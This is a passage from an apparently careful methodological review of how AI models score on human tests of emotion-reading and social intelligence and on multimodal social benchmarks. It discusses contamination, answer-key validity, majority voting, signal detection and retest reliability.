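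This comparison has the same weakness as Sühr and colleagues' personality study, because it compares hundreds of different people with repeated runs of one model. Strachan and colleagues checked whether the difference arose because people's scores vary more. They drew 500 samples of 200 people from Kim and colleagues' data, matching each sample to GPT-4o's average and spread, and GPT-4o's errors were still more concentrated. This check doesn't remove the weakness, because each sample still consisted of 200 different people.

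Comparing each group's mistakes on upright and inverted eyes gives better evidence. People made similar mistakes in both cases. When they misread "threatening", for example, they tended to choose "angry" in either orientation. GPT-4o also chose "angry" when it got the upright version wrong, but on inverted eyes it systematically chose "scared", people's least common mistake. Its errors also resembled people's more closely on upright images than on inverted ones.

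If inversion only made the eyes harder to see, GPT-4o should have made the same confusions more often, which is roughly what people did. It made different confusions, so something other than the amount of noise must have changed. A fall in accuracy alone couldn't have revealed this. The similarity between GPT-4o's errors and people's on upright faces is weak evidence of a similar process, because two processes that give similar answers on ordinary photographs can still differ on unusual ones.

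Strachan and colleagues argue that GPT-4o was still extracting information about mental states when it got inverted faces wrong. They base this on mutual information, which measures how much a person's or model's answer reveals about the correct one. But each correct word on this test always appears with the same three alternatives. If a model ignored the photographs and always picked "scared" from the set containing "threatening", its wrong answers would still help identify the set, and therefore the correct word, even though it had learned nothing from the eyes. Testing the model with the words but no photographs could show whether this happened.

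### Whether the answers were in the training data

The RMET dates from 2001 and has more than 8,000 citations. Its photographs came from magazines and copies of the test are easy to find, so GPT-4o may have seen the items and answers in training, whereas people who take the test have seldom studied the answer key. This is a common problem when models take published human tests.

Strachan and colleagues used the newer test partly to avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues published it on 17 April 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the model is very unlikely to have learned the published answers. It could still have seen some of the images, because more than 9,000 people had taken the test for the validation study, but a few images would have helped little without the answer key.

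Comparing scores on the old and new tests also suggests that memorisation wasn't the main reason for GPT-4o's success. Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, ran GPT-4o on both tests and used existing data from 17,680 people for the RMET and 9,295 for its successor. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged 89% on the old test and 81% on the new one, while people averaged 71% and 62%. If GPT-4o had relied heavily on remembered answers, its score should have fallen much further than people's, but it fell by 8 points and theirs by 9. This is only rough evidence, because scores near 90% have less room to vary.

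Akben and colleagues also did runs with ten photographs from the same test, and their correct answers, in the prompt. These runs scored slightly higher, at 91% and 85%, and the researchers combined them with the others for most of their analysis. The combined averages of 90% and 83% therefore slightly overstate GPT-4o's performance. The paper reports that GPT-4o beat even people at the 97th percentile of the RMET, by 94% to 91%, a difference of about one photograph. However, the tables conflict. One gives 84% as GPT-4o's lowest score in any run, and another puts the 3rd percentile of its scores at 77%.

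### Why a crowd of people beats repeated runs

Akben and colleagues then combined answers by vote. They drew random groups of 5 to 90 people and took the most popular word for each photograph as the group's answer. They did the same with groups of GPT-4o runs.

| Voters | People, RMET | GPT-4o, RMET | People, newer test | GPT-4o, newer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 90% | 62% | 83% |
| 5 | 93% | 92% | 83% | 84% |
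| 10 | 97% | 92% | 87% | 84% |
| 30 | 100% | 93% | 90% | 83% |
| 90 | 100% | 93% | 92% | 82% |

Five people were enough to match five runs of GPT-4o on the RMET. Larger human groups approached a perfect score, but adding runs of GPT-4o hardly improved its score.

To see why voting helps people so much, suppose each voter independently has a 71% chance of choosing the correct word for a photograph. The chance that more than half of them choose it is 85% with 5 voters, 93% with 11 and 99% with 31. The real groups did even better at first, because wrong votes are split among three words, so the correct word can win with less than half the votes.

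Voting can't correct an error that most voters share. If GPT-4o chooses the same wrong word for a photograph in 80% of its runs, a single run still has some chance of being right, but a vote among 90 runs will almost certainly be wrong. As the number of voters grows, the result for each photograph settles on whichever word a voter is most likely to choose. The score therefore approaches a limit:

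$$\text{limit} = \frac{\text{items on which the most likely answer is correct}}{\text{all items}}$$

By this reasoning, GPT-4o's limit of 93% on the RMET means that its most frequent answer was wrong for two or three of the 36 photographs. On the newer test, that answer was wrong for about six of 37. Random errors accounted for little of its total error, so removing them made little difference.

The formula also makes the human result less impressive. A crowd scores 100% on the RMET only if the official answer is the most popular one for every photograph. Because the right answer on this test is practically the same as the majority's answer, a large enough sample of people can hardly fail. On the newer test, people levelled off at about 92%, so the most popular word differed from the official answer for roughly three photographs. Either the crowd misread those faces or the official answers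 are questionable.

The experiment compares many people with one model, so it doesn't show that people generally have an advantage over AI models. Akben and colleagues acknowledge that sampling GPT-4o repeatedly is like asking one person over and over. A fairer test would compare the votes of 90 people with those of 90 different models. Even then, the models might share more errors than people do, because they learn from much of the same text.

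Adding GPT-4o to human crowds, with one run for every ten people, raised the score of the largest groups on the newer test from 92% to 95%, as one would expect if its mistakes were partly different from people's. For somebody who needs accurate labels, that may be more useful than knowing whether GPT-4o or people score higher. But Akben and colleagues overreach when they say that GPT-4o would misread about 7% of emotional expressions in practice. The figure describes photographs on one test that gives four words to choose from, and there is no such list when reading people's expressions at a clinic or a border.

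### Faces from several ethnic groups

All the RMET photographs show white people, so a high score might not generalize to other faces. In their 2024 preprint, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more accurate on white than on non-white faces in the newer test, while people's accuracy did not differ significantly. The abstract of the journal version no longer mentions this gap, so the finding is probably best treated as tentative.

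OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of another study, reports results from versions of the RMET with white, Black and Korean faces. GPT-4o scored 83%, 94% and 86% respectively, or 30, 34 and 31 correct answers out of 36. The summary presents these scores as evidence that the model has no ethnic bias, but the largest difference is four answers, which is too small to establish a bias or rule one out. The versions also use different photographs, so one set may be easier than the others.

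The summary also gives an average human accuracy of 26.3%, barely above guessing. That number is almost certainly a raw score of about 26 out of 36, or 73%. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, a pilot study with GPT-4 and Google's Bard, gives the normal range as 26 to 30. With that correction, GPT-4o's apparent lead falls from 62 percentage points to about 15.

Results from one eye test may not carry over to another model or another set of photographs. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025), GPT-4o averaged 83% on a different test with 48 items, compared with 67% for a sample of master's students. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 40%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81% on anger but 6% on happiness, or about half an item out of eight. Yet all three models explained written social situations far more reliably than they read faces, with perfect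 scores on a set of short stories about white lies, misunderstandings and other social situations.

The paper claims that models outperformed humans, but the best human group in that comparison was British eight-year-olds. This makes the perfect story scores less impressive than the claim suggests.

### Emotional intelligence tests and their answer keys

Tests of emotional intelligence ask people to recognise, understand or manage emotions. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six language models scored on five of these tests: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

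The tests all use only text, so they don't measure whether a model can read a face or a voice. The answer keys come from several sources.

| Test | What the test taker chooses | Source of the answer key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | the most effective action for somebody in an unpleasant situation | expert judgement | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | the emotion somebody would most likely feel, or its cause | a theory linking emotions to how people appraise events | 78% | 60% |
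| GEMOK-Blends | two emotions that fit a longer description | patterns of cues from theory and earlier data | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | two thoughts in response to one's own emotion at work | a classification of strategies as helpful or harmful | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | a response to another person's emotion at work | a theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

In one item from the last test, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test taker's meeting. The options include listening at the risk of being late, cancelling the meeting to go for coffee, and offering to talk another day. Several of these could be kind, depending on the colleague and the meeting. The theory divides responses into five styles, including compromise and avoidance, and specifies when each is best. A person who chooses a different response from the one the theory recommends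 may be bad at handling emotions or may disagree with the theory.

A model might have an advantage on these tests because it has read about the theories behind them. This would be real knowledge and could help it give good advice. Contamination, where a model has seen the test items in training, is also possible because the full item lists for three of the tests are available online. The high scores show that the models could pick the answers experts and theories favour, but not that a model would recognise an upset colleague without a written description, or stop giving advice when he only wanted somebody to listen.

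The size of the gap also depends on the people in the comparison. The 60% for the STEU comes from 200 Australian undergraduates, but Williams and Rosman compare their models with psychology students in Sydney who averaged 71%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored 71%, which is well above the first group's average but equal to the second's. Schlegel and colleagues' significance tests treat the 60 runs of six models as 60 separate test takers, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But the conclusion that these models beat the original samples doesn't depend on the significance tests, because every model beat the human average on every test it took.

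The models also tended to get the same items wrong, with an ICC of 0.88 across 105 items. The models' and people's success rates on the items had a correlation of 0.46, so items that were easier for people tended to be easier for models. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that models and people may use the clues in the text in a similar way. The correlation could also come from badly written wrong options, which would make an item easier for both.

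Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the tests, and 467 people took both versions. The two were about equally difficult on average, and their scores correlated at 0.46. This suggests that ChatGPT-4 could do more than recognise familiar items. But the original tests weren't very consistent in this sample either. Four of the five had an internal consistency below 0.60, well under the 0.70 that Tsui and colleagues accept in early research, though two of those four were short forms, which tend to be less consistent.

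Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with another human test in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*. Results differ sharply on questionnaires about the test taker's own feelings. On one that asks how far people share others' emotions, Williams and Rosman found that GPT-4o scored 14, while psychology students averaged about 45. The low score reflects how GPT-4o describes itself, and its developer may have trained it to deny having feelings, so the score is poor evidence of how it would treat a distressed person.

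Another way to test whether a model has an ability is to change the task but keep the required reasoning the same. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, found that GPT-4o matched people on a simple theory-of-mind task but failed a logically equivalent one. A person who solved the first by working out what somebody wants and believes should also solve the second, so GPT-4o's failure suggests that it relied on something specific to the first task. Newer models may pass both.

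### From photographs to films

The MASC, the film about friends at a dinner party, is probably the best of the human tests that researchers have given to a multimodal model. Its retest reliability in people was high, although few studies have measured it, and viewers must keep track of what several characters know and want. In *The next frontier in mindreading?*, Refoua, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) uploaded the 15-minute film, with sound, to Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked the 45 multiple-choice questions at the usual points. The model took the test six times, twice at each of three randomness settings, and scored between 36 and 40. A sample of 1,230 American undergraduates averaged 33.2.

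The model's average score was 38.5, which is 0.92 standard deviations above the students' mean. If the students' scores were normally distributed, 38.5 would be higher than about 82% of them. The paper reports that the difference is statistically significant, but the calculation treats six runs of one model as six independent test takers, so it is unclear what population the result is meant to describe.

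The MASC sorts wrong answers by type, much as Strachan and colleagues did with the eyes test: reading too much into a character's behaviour, reading too little into it, or overlooking the character's thoughts and feelings. The model read too much into behaviour in 41% of its errors and too little in 46%, compared with 47% and 35% for people. It may therefore have been slightly more inclined to read too little into behaviour. But it made only 39 errors across all six runs, and if it missed many of the same questions each time, the percentages could depend on fewer than ten questions.

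Refoua and colleagues checked for contamination more carefully than most. The MASC's distributors give it only to researchers under licence, and Gemini couldn't identify the test, list its questions or supply the answers when asked. They also argue that a model trained on the answers would have scored close to 45. This argument is weak because a model might remember only some of the answers, and it can also learn from material it can't recite. The restricted distribution is the most convincing part of their case.

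Even without contamination, the model may have got most of its answers from the dialogue. Researchers could check by testing it on the transcript alone, the silent film alone, and both together.

*Emotional capabilities evaluation of multimodal large language model* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Acta Psychologica Sinica*) compared models' judgments of emotion with people's. It used two-person conversations from 15 Chinese-language films, with 149 lines of dialogue in total. For each line, 36 people chose up to three of 16 emotions for the speaker or the listener. The researchers correlated the models' answers with the pattern of people's choices, so they did not need an answer key that declared one interpretation correct.

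When GPT-4 with vision, a 2023 OpenAI model, had to recognise basic emotions such as anger, its answers correlated with people's at 0.48 given both dialogue and pictures, 0.42 given dialogue alone and 0.26 given pictures alone. The difference between 0.48 and 0.42 was not statistically significant. For more complex emotions, such as contempt or disappointment, the correlations were 0.48 with both, 0.41 with dialogue and 0.35 with pictures. Adding pictures did increase agreement with people on these complex emotions, but the model reached most of that agreement with dialogue alone.

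These correlations are much less impressive than the scores on the multiple-choice tests. Zhou and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.98 for the human answers, so noise in those answers can't explain the gap. Choosing among 16 emotions, several of which might fit, is harder than choosing among four prepared options, and closer to ordinary life, where nobody supplies a short list. But the models were already old in 2025, so the size of the gap is out of date.

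The models and the participants saw three still frames for each line, with the dialogue in writing, although the paper calls its scenes dynamic. They therefore couldn't hear tone of voice or notice pauses before answers. Contamination is also harder to exclude than with the MASC, because some of the films are well known, such as *Infernal Affairs*. The researchers replaced the characters' names with letters and told the models to clear their memories of the films. A prompt can't delete what a model has learned, so only replacing the names is likely to have reduced contamination much.

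## What fixed question sets for models measure

Many AI researchers now write their own social questions instead of borrowing tests from psychologists. They can make the questions new, numerous and hard, which avoids some of the problems with human tests. But a benchmark score also depends on how the researchers chose the clips, wrote the wrong answers and recruited people to compare with the models. These choices can shift the score by tens of percentage points.

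### How researchers build a social video benchmark

To build *SIV-Bench*, Kong, Zu and colleagues (2026) started with 14 kinds of relationship, such as parent and child or boss and employee. They used a language model to suggest search terms for each, then downloaded about 5,000 clips from TikTok and YouTube. They dropped clips without a clear interaction and clips with several at once, such as a large family posing for a photograph. The remaining 2,792 clips last 32 seconds on average. Viewers can agree more easily about clear scenes, but socially competent people also have to handle scenes with several interactions at once.

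Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote about ten questions per clip, with answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini added four wrong options (distractors) to each. Three models attempted the questions, and the researchers discarded every question that all three got right. At least two people checked each remaining question, and it stayed in only if they independently agreed on the answer. Annotators wrote another 2,359 questions, bringing the total to 5,455. A final automatic step evened out the style and length of the options, because a model might otherwise learn, for example, that the longest option is usually right.

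Discarding the questions that models get right lowers their scores on the finished benchmark. Suppose three models each answer 80% of the draft questions correctly and their errors are independent. All three will be right on 0.8³, or about 51%, of the drafts. After the researchers delete those, each model's accuracy on the rest is

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.59$$

The score falls from 80% to 59% although the models haven't changed, and it falls further if they tend to make the same mistakes. The filter is defensible, since questions that every model can answer don't help rank the models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 62.4% on SIV-Bench, the best of any model tested, doesn't mean that it misreads 38% of ordinary social scenes.

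The human baseline also needs careful interpretation. Kong and colleagues couldn't afford one for the full benchmark, so three crowdworkers answered the 200 questions on which the models had made the most errors. They got 74.4% right, against 45.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap is probably much smaller on the full benchmark.

### Social-IQ without the video

The best-known benchmark of this kind, *Social-IQ* (Zadeh, Chan and colleagues, 2019), asks questions about videos of natural social situations. For one question about a discussion between a woman and a man in a white shirt, the options include that she is blaming him, that they are blaming each other, and that they are having a romantic conversation. The benchmark has 1,250 videos, 7,500 questions and 52,500 right and wrong answers. Zadeh and colleagues report that people were right 95% of the time.

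*VEGAS* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at first, a model given only the questions and answers scored close to chance. Later systems built on large language models more than doubled that accuracy, but mostly by reading the text. *DeSIQ* (Guo, Li and Haffari, 2023) reports that a small language model scored 100% on the first version of Social-IQ without any video. The model had learned to recognise the right answers by their wording, since one that small could hardly have understood every scene without seeing it.

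Researchers can remove the question as well as the video. If the model sees only the answer options, any score above chance comes from how people wrote them. Adding the question back shows how much the model can work out from general knowledge, for example that a woman is probably upset if somebody has just thrown away her food. In *VEGAS*, adding the video as well lowered the baseline system's score by 0.43%. Li and colleagues trained their own system to pick out the frames relevant to each question, and adding the video raised its score by 9.28%.

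Another check is to change the distractors. Guo, Li and Haffari replaced every wrong option with the right answer to another question, chosen at random. Every option is then a right answer to something, so a model can't succeed just by knowing what right answers sound like. The swap may introduce a new clue, though, because an answer about why a man is laughing is unlikely to fit a question about a baby. For *Social IQa*, a text benchmark with a similar name, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) had writers supply the right answer to a different but related question, which then served as a distractor. If the question is why Jordan did something, a distractor might be a sensible answer to what Jordan will do next.

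The second version, Social-IQ 2.0, still has some of the original problem. *SOCIAL CAPTION* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026) used 943 of its questions, each with four options. A small text-only model given a transcript of the dialogue got 64.6% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 82.1% with video frames and a transcript. With frames alone it got 79.2%, close to lay people's score of roughly 85%, so it evidently didn't depend on the dialogue. However, showing that the 79.2% came from the frames would also require its score with only the questions and options.

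The same researchers had people rate, on a scale from 6 to 30, the models' written descriptions of whatever in a clip was relevant to a question. Two small models with nearly identical multiple-choice scores, both about 68%, received average ratings of 8.9 and 19.9. The multiple-choice scores did not reflect this difference, though some of it may be due to brevity, since the scale rewards detail.

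### What newer benchmarks add

*Social Genome* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's reasoning as well as its answer. People wrote 1,486 chains of reasoning about 272 videos. Each chain has about four steps, which are tied to something visible, something said, a tone of voice or background knowledge. For the woman whose project is cancelled, a chain might cite her smile, her words, her flat voice and the fact that people often hide disappointment at work. A model that chooses "disappointed" for an unrelated reason would score badly on its reasoning. But two people can read the same scene correctly from different cues, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

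SIV-Bench adds relationships and prediction. With subtitles, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 85% on what is visible in a clip, 62% on what might happen next or under other conditions, and 55% on emotions, intentions, attitudes and relationships. Relationships were the hardest part for most models, which often mistook a boss and an employee for colleagues, or a coach and a player for teammates. They seem to overlook who has authority. However, some of the difficulty comes from the format, because the relationship questions list 14 options and the others five, so guessing gets 7% right instead of 20%. Nobody can observe the answers to the questions about other conditions, such as how a caretaker would act if a patient were more receptive to spoken instructions.

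In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people and models whether the two people in a 20-second clip had met before, a question with a factual answer. Half of the 96 pairs were strangers. All the pairs were discussing the same kind of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic reveals little about whether they knew each other. Given only a transcript, neither people nor models did reliably better than chance.

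With picture and sound, the average person judged 60.9% of the clips correctly. The majority vote of everyone who saw each clip was right for 71.9%, and the best of the 26 models, a version of Gemini, got 66.7%. The model got five fewer clips right than the majority vote, which isn't a statistically significant difference. But 96 clips are too few to show that the two are equally good, since the 95% interval for the model alone runs from 57% to 75%.

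The model also reached its score in a different way. It recognised 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the pairs who knew each other, while the crowd was about equally good at both. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the tendency to favour one answer:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

H is the share of acquainted pairs that the observer classifies as acquainted, F is the share of strangers that the observer classifies as acquainted, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the model, H is 0.42 and F is 0.09 after a small-sample correction, which gives a d′ of 1.12 and a c of 0.77. The crowd's d′ is 1.16 and its c is 0.06. The two could tell the pairs apart about equally well, but the model needed much more evidence before classifying a pair as acquainted. With the same d′ and no bias,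 it would have been right about 71% of the time. The bias is probably easy to correct, but until it is corrected, a meeting assistant with this bias would mistake most people who know each other for strangers.

FriendBench would be a poor test for ranking individual people. Accuracy depended six or seven times as much on the clip as on the person watching it, and people's ratings of their own social intelligence were almost unrelated to their accuracy with sound or video. The test can still be used to compare models with people in general, as Girard and colleagues do.

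*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has no answer options. The model answers in its own words, and another AI model checks the answer against a list of required points. The benchmark, released in October 2026, has 522 questions about images and silent clips. Some questions are social, and others are about physical space, causes or patterns. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% right, and people got 93.1%. On the social questions alone, the figures were 46.1% and 89.1%. Without the images and clips, GPT-6 Astra got only 6.6%, so it can't have answered many questions from the text alone. The grading is also unlikely to explain the gap, because judge models from three companies gave nearly the same scores.

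*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, one of the two companies behind the benchmark, gives an example question. Several people are standing around a light aircraft, and the question is whether they are visitors or crew preparing it. Three leading models each answered "visitors" on all three attempts. The right answer is crew, because the access panels are open. Guo and colleagues classify this question under social roles, but answering it mainly requires noticing that the panels are open and knowing what that means.

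Their error analysis supports the same conclusion. On the theory-of-mind questions, misjudged intentions caused only 23% of the failures. Models missed the decisive visual cue in 39% of failures and misidentified a person, object or role in another 22%. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could use software tools to inspect the material again, its accuracy on the social questions rose by 22 points. The low social scores therefore largely reflect errors in perception and are only weak evidence that models lack social knowledge.

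### NICE, a benchmark built by psychometric procedure

*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes its situations in words, so it does not test perception. The team tried to follow psychometric practice throughout. They drew up a framework from eight theories of human social intelligence and interviews with ten experts. Sixteen experts rated its components for necessity, relevance and distinctness, five discussed the disputed ones, and a further panel compared the components in pairs to set their weights. The final framework has 11 dimensions divided into 34 narrow skills.

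Two researchers with psychology training then wrote 137 items, each aimed at one skill, adapting about two thirds from existing material. Twelve evaluators who hadn't written any items rated them for clarity, fit and neutrality. The researchers revised any item that scored below 3.5 out of 5 until it passed.

Each item describes a situation in Chinese and gives three possible responses, which the test taker ranks from best to worst. An answer is correct only if the whole order is right, so guessing earns about 17%. Five models took the test three times each and averaged 75.1%. Fourteen adult native Chinese speakers, all with at least an undergraduate-level education, averaged 70.4%. The table shows five of the dimensions.

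| Dimension | Items | Weight | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social understanding | 12 | 22% | 81% | 82% |
| Communication | 12 | 16% | 43% | 52% |
| Using emotional information | 12 | 11% | 96% | 83% |
| Relationship management | 13 | 5% | 85% | 85% |
| Social responsibility | 12 | 4% | 90% | 73% |

The models' largest lead is in social responsibility, which covers things like protecting private information. The experts considered this dimension relatively unimportant. Applying the dimensions' weights reduces the models' overall lead from 4.7 points to 3.8.

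### How much 137 items can show

The 137 items are only a sample, so scores on NICE have a sampling error. For a single test taker who gets 75.1% right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.751 \times 0.249}{137}} \approx 0.037$$

The 95% interval runs from 68% to 82%, about 7 points either way. That is wider than the models' lead, so the lead might seem easy to explain by chance.

But the models and the people answered the same items. If another sample happened to be harder, both would score lower and the difference between them would change less. What matters is how often they disagree. Suppose a model gets 103 items right and a person gets 96. If b is the number of items that only the model got right, c the number that only the person got right, and n the total, the standard error of the difference is

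$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

If the model gets 9 items right that the person gets wrong, and the person gets 2 right that the model gets wrong, the model leads by 5.1 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 9.8. If those numbers are 27 and 20, the lead is the same but the interval is −4.7 to 14.9. The lead can be estimated much more precisely when the model and the person tend to miss the same items.

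Qi and colleagues report an interval of 1.4 to 8.1 points for the difference between the average of all the models and the average of all the people. So the models' lead on these items is probably real but small, and it varies by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the average person by about 11 items, Qwen3.6-plus by three and Claude Opus 4.7 by one. The paper's significance test is less convincing because it counts five models run three times each as 15 models.

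The finding about communication is less certain. With 12 items, each is worth 8.3 points, so people's 9-point lead there is about one item. People and all five models did worst on communication, and the evaluators had rated its items lowest for clarity and for having a stable answer, so some of the difficulty may come from the items themselves.

One of those items, about a first meeting, does reveal an odd judgement. One of the possible responses is to bow at 180 degrees. All the models and people chose the right response as best, and ten of the 14 people ranked the bow last. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked it second every time, and GPT-5.5's stated reason was that it was polite. Asking only for the best response would not have shown this difference.

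### What expert agreement can validate

The experts' work is good evidence about the content of NICE. If 12 trained people find an item clear and think it fits the skill it is meant to test, the item probably isn't badly worded or off topic. This supports the scoring step in Kane's chain from answers to conclusions. The fact that every item passed is less impressive, because any item with a low rating was revised and then rated again by the same evaluator.

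The experts judged the items, not test takers' answers, so their agreement can't establish that the 11 dimensions are separate abilities. Researchers would need answers from many test takers to see whether items from the same dimension correlate more strongly than items from different ones. Fourteen people and five models are far too few. The evidence is even weaker for the narrow skills, which have only about two items each in communication. Claude Opus 4.7 got every item on multi-turn conversation right and Qwen3.6-plus got none, but that difference could reflect only a couple of questions.

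Agreement among experts also can't show that their ranking is right. The average person's ranking differed from the experts' on three items in ten. Those people may have been wrong, but as with the emotional intelligence tests, models may agree with the experts because they were trained on the same psychology the experts studied. Finding out which responses work better would require trying them on real people.

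### Why models lead on some benchmarks and trail on others

The results so far look contradictory.

| Benchmark | Material | Source of the answer key | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | text | expert ranking | 79% | 70% |
| Social-IQ 2.0 | frames and transcript | annotators | 82% | about 85% |
| FriendBench | video with sound | recorded fact | 67% | 61% average, 72% by vote |
| SIV-Bench, 200 hardest | video | agreement between annotators | 46% | 74% |
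| Humanity's Sixth Sense, social | images and silent video | unanimous reviewers | 46% | 89% |

Much of the variation in the human column comes from the choice of items. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, annotators drafted 3,466 questions, and three rounds of review removed any that were ambiguous or tested only eyesight. People agree on the remaining 522, so it isn't surprising that 20 more people agreed too. Suppose 95% of people would give the keyed answer to each question in one half of a draft set, and 60% would do so for each question in the other half. People would average about 78% on the full set, but 95% if the researchers kept only the first half. NICE kept the items on which ordinary people disagreed with the experts.

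This selection raises human scores, but it doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra failed more than half of the social questions, because clear questions should be easier for a capable model too. The models' low scores have more to do with silent video, where they have to find the evidence themselves, and with open answers, where they can't eliminate options. In NICE, by contrast, the writer has already found the evidence and described it.

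The human participants also differ, as NICE used 14 educated Chinese adults, SIV-Bench used three crowdworkers and FriendBench used about 90 US residents for each version. Because all these things vary at once, the table can't show how much each contributes. A cleaner experiment would give the same people and models the same scenes, once as video and once as a written description.

Guo and colleagues interpret their answer key more carefully than most. They treat their theory-of-mind scores as a measure of how often answers agree with the annotators' judgement, not whether they are right about the people in the pictures. The same interpretation applies to any benchmark whose answer key comes from viewers. On such a benchmark, scores of 89% for people and 46% for the best model mean that people agree with the viewers far more often than the model does. This is useful to know about a system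 that has to work among people, even where the viewers are wrong.

### How common these weaknesses are

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About a third (32%) compared models with people. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of the papers couldn't tell whether a 5-point lead was more than chance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

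Just over half of the papers (53%) presented some evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes papers in which the developers only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The judgements were also difficult, and when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The review left out benchmarks that require audio or video, so its percentages don't cover most of the benchmarks discussed here. NICE and FriendBench are well above average by the review's standards, since both define what they measure, recruit people for comparison and report intervals. Neither relates its scores to how models treat the people they talk to.

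### Whether films and natural clips give ecological validity

Film clips resemble daily life more than written stories do, and Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *MovieGraph-ToM*, claim an "unprecedented level of ecological validity" for about 65,000 questions on 30 feature films. For each question, however, the models get a script excerpt and at most five still frames, already chosen for relevance, instead of the film itself. The questions therefore don't test whether a model can notice which moments matter, as a person must when watching a film or sitting through a family dinner.

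Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-place score of 92.0% may also partly reflect how the answer key was made. The model drafted the account of what the characters think and why things happen, so it was answering questions based on its own interpretation of the films. At least two AI models checked each part of the account, and a human expert or a further model settled their disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Pro may still simply be the best of the models tested.

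One model's accuracy fell from 96.4% on questions with one right option to 70.8% on questions with several. Wei and colleagues conclude that plausible wrong options easily mislead models. But much of the fall could occur because questions with several right options require the model to judge every option correctly. A model that judges each of four options correctly 92% of the time will get all four right about 72% of the time (0.92⁴) if its errors are independent.

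Unscripted clips avoid the artificiality of acting, but the pairs in FriendBench talked in a motion-capture studio, with microphones on their clothes and a set question to discuss. Good results on FriendBench might therefore not carry over to video calls between colleagues.

Recorded clips also let models use later events to interpret earlier ones. *Towards Online Multimodal Social Interaction Understanding* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps, using videos of people playing a game in which some players hide their roles. The task is to work out whom a speaker is addressing or talking about. In one example, a player asks "you saw villager and werewolf when you were seer, right?", and another player answers "Yeah". Anyone who has heard the reply can tell who was being asked, but the players had to know before hearing it.

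When Li and colleagues withheld everything after the critical moment, accuracy on three such tasks fell by an average of about 7 points for people, 5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the later context, people still got about 71% right, compared with about 22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 7-point figure for people is rough because each person saw the shortened version first and the longer one second, so seeing the material twice may explain part of the difference. The human scores are also all multiples of a fifteenth, which suggests a small sample.

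A benchmark that shows the model what happens after the critical moment tends to overestimate how well the model could follow a conversation as a participant. Stopping the clip at that moment removes this advantage, although the model is still only watching the conversation.

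## Repeating a test on the same model

Most evaluations of language models run a prompt once and treat the output as the model's behaviour, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out. A second run might give a different score. Psychologists check for this by testing people twice, but the results of retesting a model have to be interpreted differently.

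### What a retest assumes

When researchers gave the Spanish students the eyes test again after a year, they assumed that each student was still the same individual, that passing moods had faded, that few students remembered their earlier answers, and that the ability to read eyes had stayed much the same. If these assumptions hold, most of the difference between a student's two scores is error. For comparison, Lin cites a well-validated personality inventory whose retest reliability over eight weeks is 0.76 to 0.84.

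A model can usually repeat a test without remembering the items, because a request sent through a developer's interface (API) normally carries over nothing from earlier requests. The time between runs makes no difference unless the provider changes something. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) explains that repeated runs therefore measure how much a model's answers vary for a given input, not how stable a trait is over time. Consumer chat apps may carry over memories from earlier conversations, which is one reason to test through the API. Within a single conversation, a model's earlier answers also influence its later ones, which may account for part of its consistency.

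A person's answers vary with mood and attention, while a model's vary mostly because of random sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens.

A model can also change without the tester knowing, because providers sometimes update it under the same name. Lin warns that evidence of reliability applies only to the version tested. But in one study that Lin describes, the personality scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed stable for about four months, across two versions.

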